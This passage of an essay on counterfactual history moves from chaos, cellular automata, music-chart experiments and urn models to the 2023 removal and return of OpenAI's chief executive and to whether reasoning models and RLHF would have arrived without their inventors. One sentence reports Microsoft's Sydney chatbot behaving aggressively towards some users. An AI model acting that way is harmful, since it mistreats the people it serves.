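Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose greenhouse gases warm a region by 0.2 degrees a decade, and natural variation changes the difference between two decades' averages by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. After twenty years the expected warming is 0.4 degrees, but the region would still cool in about 21 percent of runs. After eighty years the expected warming is 1.6 degrees, and the region would cool in fewer than one run in a thousand. Averaging over the whole planet reduces the random variation, because a warm spell in one place often coincides with a cold one elsewhere. If it cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 degrees,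 only about 3 runs in 100,000 would show cooling after twenty years.

The warming trend persists across runs because the random variation stays within bounds while the effect of the gases keeps growing. But Kay and her colleagues set the gas levels in advance, and nothing that happens in a run can alter them. A simulated hurricane can't change emissions by closing a coal mine or making a president lose an election. In history, people cause the slow changes as well as the sudden ones, so altering an event could also alter the long-term trend that was expected to continue despite it.

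### Chaos in the theory of history

In 1991 *History and Theory* published two articles that applied these ideas to historical explanation. George Reisch argued that if history is chaotic, historians cannot explain a distant outcome from general laws and starting conditions, because they would have to know those conditions in impossible detail, and so they have to follow events step by step, as in a narrative. Deirdre McCloskey argued that where history behaves like a nonlinear equation, an event too small for anyone to notice may decide a great one, as in the proverb about the kingdom lost for want of a horseshoe nail.

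Paul Roth and Thomas Ryckman replied in 1995 with "Chaos, Clio, and Scientistic Illusions of Understanding". They objected that chaos is a property of particular mathematical systems and that historians have no equations of that kind for human affairs. People knew long before chaos theory that small causes can have large effects, as in the proverb about the horseshoe nail, and borrowing the theory's vocabulary doesn't explain why a particular kingdom fell.

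Roth and Ryckman are right that the mathematics does not carry over. Lorenz had equations he could run twice, which let him argue that the atmosphere was unstable. History has no such equations, but that is not evidence that it is stable. Small changes can also lead to large ones through the weather, and showing this requires no theory of human behaviour. If weather is unpredictable beyond a few weeks, then a trivial disturbance in the spring of 1945 could have kept away the cloud that saved Kokura from the second atomic bomb. Its people would have died instead of Nagasaki's, with no obvious effect on who won the war.

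### Fearon's rule

The political scientist James Fearon drew a practical rule from cellular automata, which are much simpler than the weather. His chapter in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, edited by Tetlock and Belkin (1996), compares history to them. The simplest kind is a row of black or white cells, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next colour from the present colours of the cells around it. According to Levy's summary, Fearon found that cellular automata are regular in the short term and irregular in the long term.

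Two simple rules for a row of black and white cells, chosen here for illustration, show how much the effect of a small change depends on the system. Under the first, each cell takes the colour most common among itself and its two neighbours. A single black cell in a white stretch turns white after one step, but two black cells side by side stay black permanently.

Under the second rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise turns white. Suppose we change one cell in a long row and compare the result with the original. Two cells differ after one step, four after three steps and eight after seven. After eight steps only two cells differ, one at each end of the affected stretch. Anyone who looked at that moment might think the change had almost washed out, but after fifteen steps sixteen cells differ.

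Fearon concluded that we should judge a counterfactual only when we understand the causes well and the outcome is close in time and space to the changed event. Over a longer range, the causes start to interact and the result becomes chaotic. By this standard, we can discuss whether Gore would have asked Congress for authority to use force in 2002, but we can hardly discuss what Iraq would look like today.

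Lebow reads the rule as requiring the antecedent to produce the intended consequent and little else. He thinks this is unworkable and would exclude some of the most valuable counterfactuals. Almost any change has several effects, and he doubts that one powerful enough to test a theory could make only one small difference to the world. Theories of world politics usually concern large things, such as the number of great powers or their systems of government, which a single minor accident can't change. He also cites the political scientist Steven Weber, who complained that the rule encourages scholars to vary only the factors they already know about. To be sure that an effect is minimal, they would need to understand the case so well that they wouldn't need a counterfactual.

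Fearon suggested that even when we can't show that a cause would have led to a particular outcome, we may be able to show that the actual outcome would not have occurred without that cause. This weaker claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require describing the alternative world.

Lebow's objections show that the rule has drawbacks, but distant consequences are still just as hard to trace. He himself says that a butterfly effect may be impossible to identify even afterwards. He borrows an example from the systems theorist Magoroh Maruyama, who imagined a settler on the American plains waking to a beautiful morning and taking it as a sign to stay. A city grows up there, and a century later researchers have no way of discovering why.

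Fearon's rule wrongly treats distance in time as the main obstacle. Kay's climate runs are useless for predicting the weather on a given day in 2080 but quite informative about whether the 2080s will be warmer than the 1920s. Levy similarly concedes in a footnote that the overall value of the stock market is easier to predict over the long term than the short. He also reads the rule less strictly than Lebow does, saying that it permits long causal chains if the analyst admits how uncertain they are.

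### Eight charts for the same songs

Researchers can't rerun the history of a human society, but they can use a website to create several small societies at once. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants who chose to listen to a song had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it.

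The website randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs, and the rest to also see how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. It randomly split this second group among eight "worlds" and showed people download counts only from their own world. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and random assignment made the audiences alike on average.

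In the first of two such experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the independent listeners. On average, better songs also did better in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts, writing in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2007, gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had a 50 percent chance of finishing in a world's top five, compared with about 10 percent if quality had made no difference.

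Different audiences would produce slightly different charts even if listeners didn't influence one another. To measure this, the researchers randomly split the independent listeners into two groups and compared the songs' shares, repeating this a thousand times. The eight worlds differed from one another by more than these groups did, and by more in the second experiment than in the first. The additional difference came from people seeing what others had chosen.

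The experiment measures how far outcomes spread when many small accidents differ at once. It doesn't test a minimal rewrite of history, since each world had an entirely different set of visitors. But it does show that knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not have been enough to predict the winners. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated it with 2,930 participants whose backgrounds and tastes were rather different, and got similar results.

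In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more unequal than among the independent listeners, with popular songs gaining a larger share and unpopular songs a smaller one. Anyone who had seen a few of the worlds could have predicted that the next would have a runaway hit, but not which song it would be.

### Two urns

The music charts worked somewhat like an urn of balls in two colours, from which someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely next time, much as each download made a song more attractive to the next visitor. In a second urn, used for comparison, the person adds a ball of the opposite colour after each draw.

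Start both urns with three red balls and one blue. If an urn holds n balls and its red share differs from one half by x, the expected difference after the next draw is

- x in the same-colour urn, and
- x × (n − 1)/(n + 1) in the opposite-colour urn.

Averaged over many runs, the red share develops like this:

| Balls in the urn | Same colour added | Opposite colour added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 75% |
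| 5 | 75% | 65% |
| 10 | 75% | 53.3% |
| 20 | 75% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 75% | 50.03% |

The second urn has a restoring mechanism. A surplus of red makes the next ball more likely to be blue, so the share of red returns to half however the draws begin. The first urn has no mechanism to undo red's early lead. Each run settles at its own share, anywhere from nearly all blue to nearly all red, and blue still ends up with the majority in one run out of eight. The early draws matter most, since the fifth ball can move the share by as much as 15 percentage points, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a point.

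To add quality to the model, suppose that some draws are made by a fixed taste, under which red and blue are equally likely, while the others copy the urn as before. The early lead then eventually fades, however rare the taste-based draws are, but this can take a very long time. If half of the draws are based on taste, the average lead halves by the time the urn holds 17 balls. If only one in ten is, it takes more than 4,000 balls.

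Salganik and colleagues needed so many participants because they wanted their worlds to reach "reasonably steady states". Judging by the urn, those states may not have been permanent. With enough further visitors, good songs that had started badly might have climbed the charts, although most real songs lose their audience long before then.

### What has to hold still

Small accidents tend to cancel out in large numbers if they are independent of each other, as coin tosses are. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Accidents may not cancel out if each one depends on those before it. An example is an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. After 10,000 draws, the standard deviation of the red share is about 29 points, and a million draws would not reduce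 it.

The details can be extremely sensitive to small changes while the total stays stable, but only if two conditions hold. First, either early accidents must not make later ones all push the total in the same direction, or something must push the total back harder as it moves away from its usual level. Second, the accidents must not be able to change whatever sets that level. The atmosphere meets these conditions fairly well over a few decades, since a butterfly has no effect on the heat arriving from the sun. The popularity of one song does not meet them, although the inequality of the whole chart apparently does, because it depends on how listeners respond to popularity and not on which song they heard first.

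In Levy's case for a later world war, Russian power keeps growing whether or not Princip hits the archduke, just as greenhouse gases in the climate runs keep rising whatever the weather. But a region's climate is an average over thousands of days, so one freak storm hardly affects it. A handful of people in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg would have made the choice between war and peace in 1917, with no other decisions to average it with.

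## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023 and had agreed to take him back by late the following Tuesday. As in the European crises before 1914, a handful of people made the first decision, but here hundreds of others had a reason to reverse it and could do so within days. Because both the disturbance and the recovery happened, the counterfactuals are a world where the recovery fails and a world where the board never dismisses Altman.

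### Five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a business arm that could raise money from investors, while the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. OpenAI (2023) stressed this arrangement when it announced Altman's dismissal. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares, and their responsibility was to the mission. The board said it had lost confidence in Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples.

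Four directors decided to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

More of the directors' reasons for removing Altman came out under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI, accuses Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". His document is 52 pages long, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. In a deposition that The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, McCauley said the directors had come to doubt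 whether they could believe Altman.

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay on, but he quit the same day. Three more people quit after him, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

On Saturday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, told Altman it had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. A court exhibit described in Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* shows Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to file when the state office next opened. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

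On Monday Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman the leadership of a new research team, and 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board.

### Why the old course came back so quickly

The dismissal was reversed because people who stood to lose from it could threaten the board with something worse than giving in. Levy thinks German leaders would have intervened in much the same way before 1917.

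The employees were loyal to Altman, and they also had a financial stake in his return, because his dismissal endangered a planned sale of shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. They could threaten to take their knowledge elsewhere. The two interim chief executives could quit, which would leave the board with nobody to run the company.

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, and an internal Microsoft memo from January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion, according to GeekWire. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement, though McCauley recalled that Nadella wanted to restore things as they had been. The board would have been under pressure even if Nadella's account is right, because Microsoft's job offer made it possible for the staff to leave together.

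A simple model shows why the offer mattered so much. Suppose a job at OpenAI is worth 100 × (1 − q) to an employee, where q is the share of colleagues who leave, and the best job elsewhere is worth w. The employee leaves if

100 × (1 − q) < w, which means q > 1 − w/100.

The values of w in this example are invented. If w is 40, people follow their colleagues out only once more than 60 percent of the staff have left. If Microsoft's offer raises w to 70, the threshold falls to 30 percent. Suppose half of the 745 signatories were bluffing and the rest walked out. About 48 percent of the staff would have left, which is enough to empty the company with Microsoft's offer but not without it. Like the port in region B, the company had two resting points, and the offer moved the threshold between them.

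These people could act within days because they did not have to build anything first. The employees already worked together, and Microsoft already supplied their computing power. The directors could undo their decision with another vote. Shear had no time to recruit a new team or win over the existing one, whereas Frankfurt had forty years to become Germany's hub.

Nor did the people who wanted Altman back have to believe that the directors were wrong about him. Murati testified that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported, and yet she had worked for his return. Sutskever compiled the evidence against Altman and then voted to reinstate him, because he thought the company might not survive otherwise. He told the court that he "simply cared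 for it". (He also owned part of the company, a stake worth about $7 billion by the time he testified. The three independent directors had no shares.)

### If the board had held firm

After Sutskever changed his mind, the other three of the four directors still had the votes to keep Altman out. But they would have had to be willing to lose nearly all of the company's employees, so supposing that the board held firm is a larger change to history than it first appears.

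A smaller change would be for the board to publish Sutskever's evidence on the first day. Nadella complained that the directors never explained what Altman had done, and Shear wanted proof, so the document might have won them over or at least slowed them down. But Murati and Sutskever knew much of what was in it and still wanted him back, and several hundred employees with shares to sell would probably not have been harder on him.

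If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman whatever the consequences, the staff would most likely have gone to Microsoft. Nadella testified that its new subsidiary could have taken Altman, Brockman and potentially many employees, The American Bazaar reported. After his return, Altman told the staff in a message published by OpenAI that Microsoft had been "ready to welcome all of us if we couldn't achieve our primary goal". Microsoft also had rights in the technology the staff had been working on. Nadella said "It all just doesn't disappear" of OpenAI possibly imploding, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

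This is good evidence that the offer was real, but weaker evidence that 745 people would have accepted it. They signed the letter while the board could still give in, and Altman's words suggest that Microsoft was his second choice. Competition authorities might also have objected. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft's minority stake gave them little to investigate, and that this might have changed if the board had not given in.

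If OpenAI's employees had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have built similar systems on its computers, so in that respect history would have changed little. But Microsoft would have owned the work, and no nonprofit board would have had authority over it. If the directors had held firm, they could have kept control of OpenAI but lost all influence over the people they had been appointed to oversee.

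The staff might instead have dispersed. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. Some of the staff could have found backers, since Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Dispersal would have changed who led the field more than a move to Microsoft would have, because it would have spread OpenAI's methods among several competitors. But the letter is evidence against dispersal, because nearly all the staff were threatening to leave together and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

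The board also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Sutskever confirmed that the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a proposal under which it would take over the leadership. He was "not excited" about the idea, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to negotiate. Even if Amodei had agreed, the board would have gained new managers without giving Altman's supporters a reason to stay. The merged company would also have needed a great deal of computing power, perhaps from Microsoft, which would just have hired most of OpenAI's staff. This is the least likely of the three outcomes, because so many people would have had to change their minds.

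### What returned and what did not

Altman told the staff that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers. Pachocki and the other researchers came back, Murati returned to her old job, and the partnership with Microsoft continued. Anyone who describes the outcome as "Altman runs OpenAI, with Microsoft's backing" can say that the effects of the dismissal washed out in less than a week.

Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, the economist Larry Summers took the third seat, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Newly released texts, reported by GeekWire, show Altman and Microsoft executives weighing candidates for further seats. Nadella objected to two people with ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, joined the board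 in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Altman regained his seat the same month, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

The board still had the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, but every later director would know that the last attempt had ended with Altman's return. The nonprofit had few other ways to influence the company. Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. By the time of the trial, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business they were meant to oversee.

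### Would the later changes have come anyway?

Many people date OpenAI's turn away from safety to that week. Rosie Campbell, whose team prepared for the risks of AGI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had decided to close her team and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. Campbell left because she saw no other job there that would let her continue her work.

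But Campbell also described a gradual shift from research to products during her years at the company. Courthouse News reported Toner's testimony that safety had lost priority as OpenAI came to include a for-profit business, which dates from 2019. Sutskever might have left anyway, since he had spent a year building a case against Altman, who had reduced Sutskever's role the month before the dismissal. The episode probably hastened some departures, and it removed two directors who might have fought the closures, but there is much less evidence that it created the commercial pressure behind them.

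There is a stronger case that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring would have happened even without the chief executive's removal and return. OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but also a stated public purpose. The new terms removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. According to GeekWire, Microsoft ended up with a 27 percent stake and a commitment from OpenAI to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

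Fortune wrote in November 2023 that the growing tension between OpenAI's nonprofit structure and its enormous costs was much closer to a resolution, and that "the money won". On this view, the episode settled a conflict that was already under way. When the judge asked Sutskever whether powerful AI was possible without substantial capital, he answered that it was "the difference between an ant and a cat". Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, all before the old board lost power.

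That last investment makes it harder to argue that the old directors would have stopped the restructuring. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers hired, testified that in both 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. He relied on facts that Musk's side asked him to assume, but if he is right, the old board had already failed to protect the nonprofit in 2023. McCauley's growing doubts about oversight suggest that she might have resisted in 2025. Directors like her might have won better terms, but OpenAI would still have needed the money.

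On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk had sued in 2024, within a year of Altman's dismissal, so the jury must have thought he had grounds to sue well before then. This fits the view that OpenAI's commercial turn was already visible, though it doesn't show that the turn was unlawful.

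Musk said he would appeal but had not yet done so in August. Mondaq's more detailed *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* shows that only the first phase of the Oakland case had ended in May, although in November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) described the case as closed. In August the parties were still filing papers on competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, and a court-appointed mediator was seeking a settlement. A separate competition case that Musk's companies brought in Texas is due for trial on 15 March 2027.

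The board might have lost its power over Altman even without the dismissal. Three directors had left during 2023, and nobody had replaced them. The four directors who voted to remove Altman were a majority of the remaining six. If two of the empty seats had gone to his supporters, those four would have been only half the board and could not have removed him, though they would presumably have had a say in who got the seats.

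## If one laboratory had not invented reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and they adjust it to make successful attempts more likely.

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, less than ten months after Altman's return. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 placed among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the mathematics Olympiad, and credited this result to large-scale reinforcement learning.

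The smallest change to history that would have kept OpenAI from releasing o1 that month is a decision to hold the model back, perhaps because it cost too much to run. The delay would then have lasted until OpenAI changed its mind. If nobody at OpenAI had got the method to work, the delay would have depended on other laboratories. Engels would have expected one of them to invent it, just as he thought someone else would have filled Napoleon's place if Napoleon had never existed.

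### How soon the others followed

Google released an experimental "thinking" model in December 2024. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released theirs, R1 and Kimi k1.5, on the same day, 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1 (morluto, *You could have trained the Kimi K1.5*). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed on 24 February, according to a table by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

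DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an early version called R1-Zero, its researchers gave an ordinary language model problems whose answers a program could check, and had it write 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward r for a correct final answer in the required format, whatever the reasoning looked like. The training then favoured or discouraged each attempt according to its advantage,

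A = (r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It also began to write longer answers and check its own work, though nobody had given it examples of either.

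Moonshot took a somewhat different route, training its model on long worked solutions before using reinforcement learning. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports a score of 77.5 percent on AIME and claims that the model matches o1.

The formula also suggests why nobody had done this much earlier. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 85 percent if p is 0.01, but only 7 percent if p is 0.156, R1-Zero's starting accuracy on AIME. Real problems vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide. The method needed a language model that was already right some of the time, and by late 2024 several companies had one.

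Some of the other ingredients were older. Researchers had known since 2022 that asking a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. The primer *OpenAI o1* lists related research, including STaR, a 2022 method that retrained a model on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. DeepSeek researchers had published the advantage formula in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, Anthropic already had its models write some reasoning that users did not see, though OpenAI took the idea much further.

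Other laboratories wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used to master the board game Go. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, introducing its interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, called this a "holy grail" for many of them.

### Invention or imitation?

All these companies had seen o1 before they released their own models. OpenAI kept its algorithm secret and hid the model's chain of thought, but it announced that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked. Anyone deciding whether to commit a lot of computing power to the idea then knew that it could work. The 130 days therefore measure how long capable rivals took to follow OpenAI, and inventing the method without its example could have taken longer.

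OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on another's output. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, credited DeepSeek with new ideas built on other people's published work.

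OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so rivals could not simply train on it, and R1-Zero's rewards came from checking its answers. OpenAI's answers could still have helped improve the language model that DeepSeek started from. If they did, R1's release date is even weaker evidence about independent invention.

Unless o1 slowed its rivals down, they would not have released their models any sooner without it. The observed gap is therefore a lower limit on the delay, but it sets no upper limit. If DeepSeek was already working on R1 in September 2024 and seeing o1 doubled its speed, the last four months of work would otherwise have taken eight, and R1 would have appeared in May 2025. If DeepSeek began only because of o1 and would otherwise have started two years later, R1 would have appeared in January 2027. Both hypothetical histories fit R1's actual release on 20 January 2025.

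Dated records could distinguish independent development from imitation. If DeepSeek's logs show large training runs of this kind in the summer of 2024, the company was already developing a reasoning model before OpenAI's announcement. If it moved staff and computers to the project in the week after the announcement, it was probably imitating OpenAI. It would also help to know whether o1's release ended a disagreement inside these companies about whether the method was worth trying.

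Some published work appeared too soon after o1 to be a response to it. A week after OpenAI announced o1, Google DeepMind posted "Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning", which describes training a model to improve on its own first attempt, a narrower aim than OpenAI's. This work may still not have been wholly independent, because press reports about a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning had been appearing since November 2023.

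Inventions that the first inventor kept secret give a better measure of how long independent invention takes. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption method that three researchers at MIT published in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal his work until 1997, so the MIT team could not have been following him. The gap in this case was four years, but it is only one case.

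DeepSeek's formula and the DeepMind paper show that at least two other laboratories were already using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so a delay of many years is unlikely. A delay of several months to a year or so seems more plausible, but that estimate rests on a judgement about how far along those laboratories were, and they have not published the records needed to check it.

### Do inventions usually have several inventors?

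*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. The two sociologists concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. One of their examples, quoted on the technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, is the discovery of sunspots by four astronomers in 1611.

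Some gaps in such cases are very short. Brian Potter recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Gray could not have developed a telephone in those few hours, so his work must have been largely independent, but a gap of 130 days is long enough for a well-equipped laboratory to learn from a competitor.

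In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He thought other scientists would have made many of these discoveries too if the first publication had not stopped them, because scientists often abandon a project when they learn that somebody else has finished it. In his 1963 article *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Reasoning models seem to have met both conditions by 2024. Merton's point about publication also explains why the evidence is so poor, because outsiders could no longer tell an independent project from an imitation after OpenAI announced o1.

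Critics object that these lists count loosely similar inventions as the same. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Edison. Edison came very late if any glowing wire in a glass bulb counts, but most of the 23 don't qualify if the bulb must last long enough and cost little enough to light a city. Similarly, models that wrote out their reasoning existed by 2022, but none had reached o1's scores through large-scale reinforcement learning.

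Even a strict list of inventions made independently by several people would not show that inventions in general are inevitable, because it leaves out those that only one person made. Suppose the number of people who independently make a possible invention within ten years follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1. The probability that n people make it is e⁻¹/n!, so 37 percent of possible inventions are made by nobody, 37 percent by exactly one person, and 26 percent by two or more. Among the inventions that do appear, 42 percent have several inventors, and these could fill a long list. The other 58 percent would have been missing at the end of the decade if their only inventor had done something else.

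Kelly concedes that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once, as Salganik and colleagues did with their music charts.

### An inventor estimates his own effect

Paul Christiano tried to work out how much difference his own work had made. Between 2017 and 2020 he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and its developers train it to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano worked on it as a first step towards keeping more capable systems under control. Critics said RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened the dangers he was worried about.

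In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

He thought the effect was small for two reasons. Training a model to imitate good human examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, so the replacement b in Plekhanov's formula would have been almost as large as a. Other people would also have had more reason to develop RLHF as it became more valuable.

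In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. The critic also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (in fact, nearly two and a half) and the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system, Anthropic, had many of the same people.

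Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic pointed out that Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have listened to arguments against the work. The work of teams with no connection to Christiano would have been better evidence. DeepSeek's work after o1 is hard to interpret for much the same reason.

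The critic thought Microsoft had accidentally tested what would happen without RLHF. In February 2023 the company released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that behaved aggressively towards some users. One writer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, the next best method had produced a chatbot that the critic considered commercially unviable. Other commenters suspected that Microsoft had trained it badly.

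Part of the disagreement was about how the effects of separate events add up. Christiano had argued that if every important event in AI got credit for so much investment, their total effect would exceed the actual variation. He later acknowledged that independent effects don't add up this way. Their variances add, so if investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

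The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of the total. Christiano accepted that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the money might go to companies aiming directly at AGI.

Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done neither good nor harm. Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He is right, but the benefits he claimed for safety research would also have come later from somebody else, so they should be discounted in the same way.

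These estimates rest on little data, and Christiano was defending his own career. Still, asking how much sooner an invention made things happen is more useful than asking whether it was inevitable. Christiano also suggested that the number of new people entering the field might matter more than a change in timing, and an estimate in weeks leaves out that effect.

### Four months behind

R1 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models are still close behind the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. An earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had put the average at three months.

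Epoch combines many tests into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the older leader.

Even six months may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

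Test scores are also a poor guide to practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did any economically valuable work with R1, but that newer open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as Anthropic's products.

The lag shows that a level of performance does not stay exclusive to closed laboratories for long. If one of them refuses to release a model but others go ahead, similar capabilities will probably be available within a year anyway. But we cannot infer from the lag how fast the followers would advance with nobody ahead of them. A company that copies every advance four months later stays four months behind, and so does one that works alone at the same speed but started four months late. We also cannot infer how long reasoning models would have been delayed if OpenAI alone had dropped out,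 because another closed laboratory, such as Google or Anthropic, might have developed them instead.

### What a replacement leaves changed

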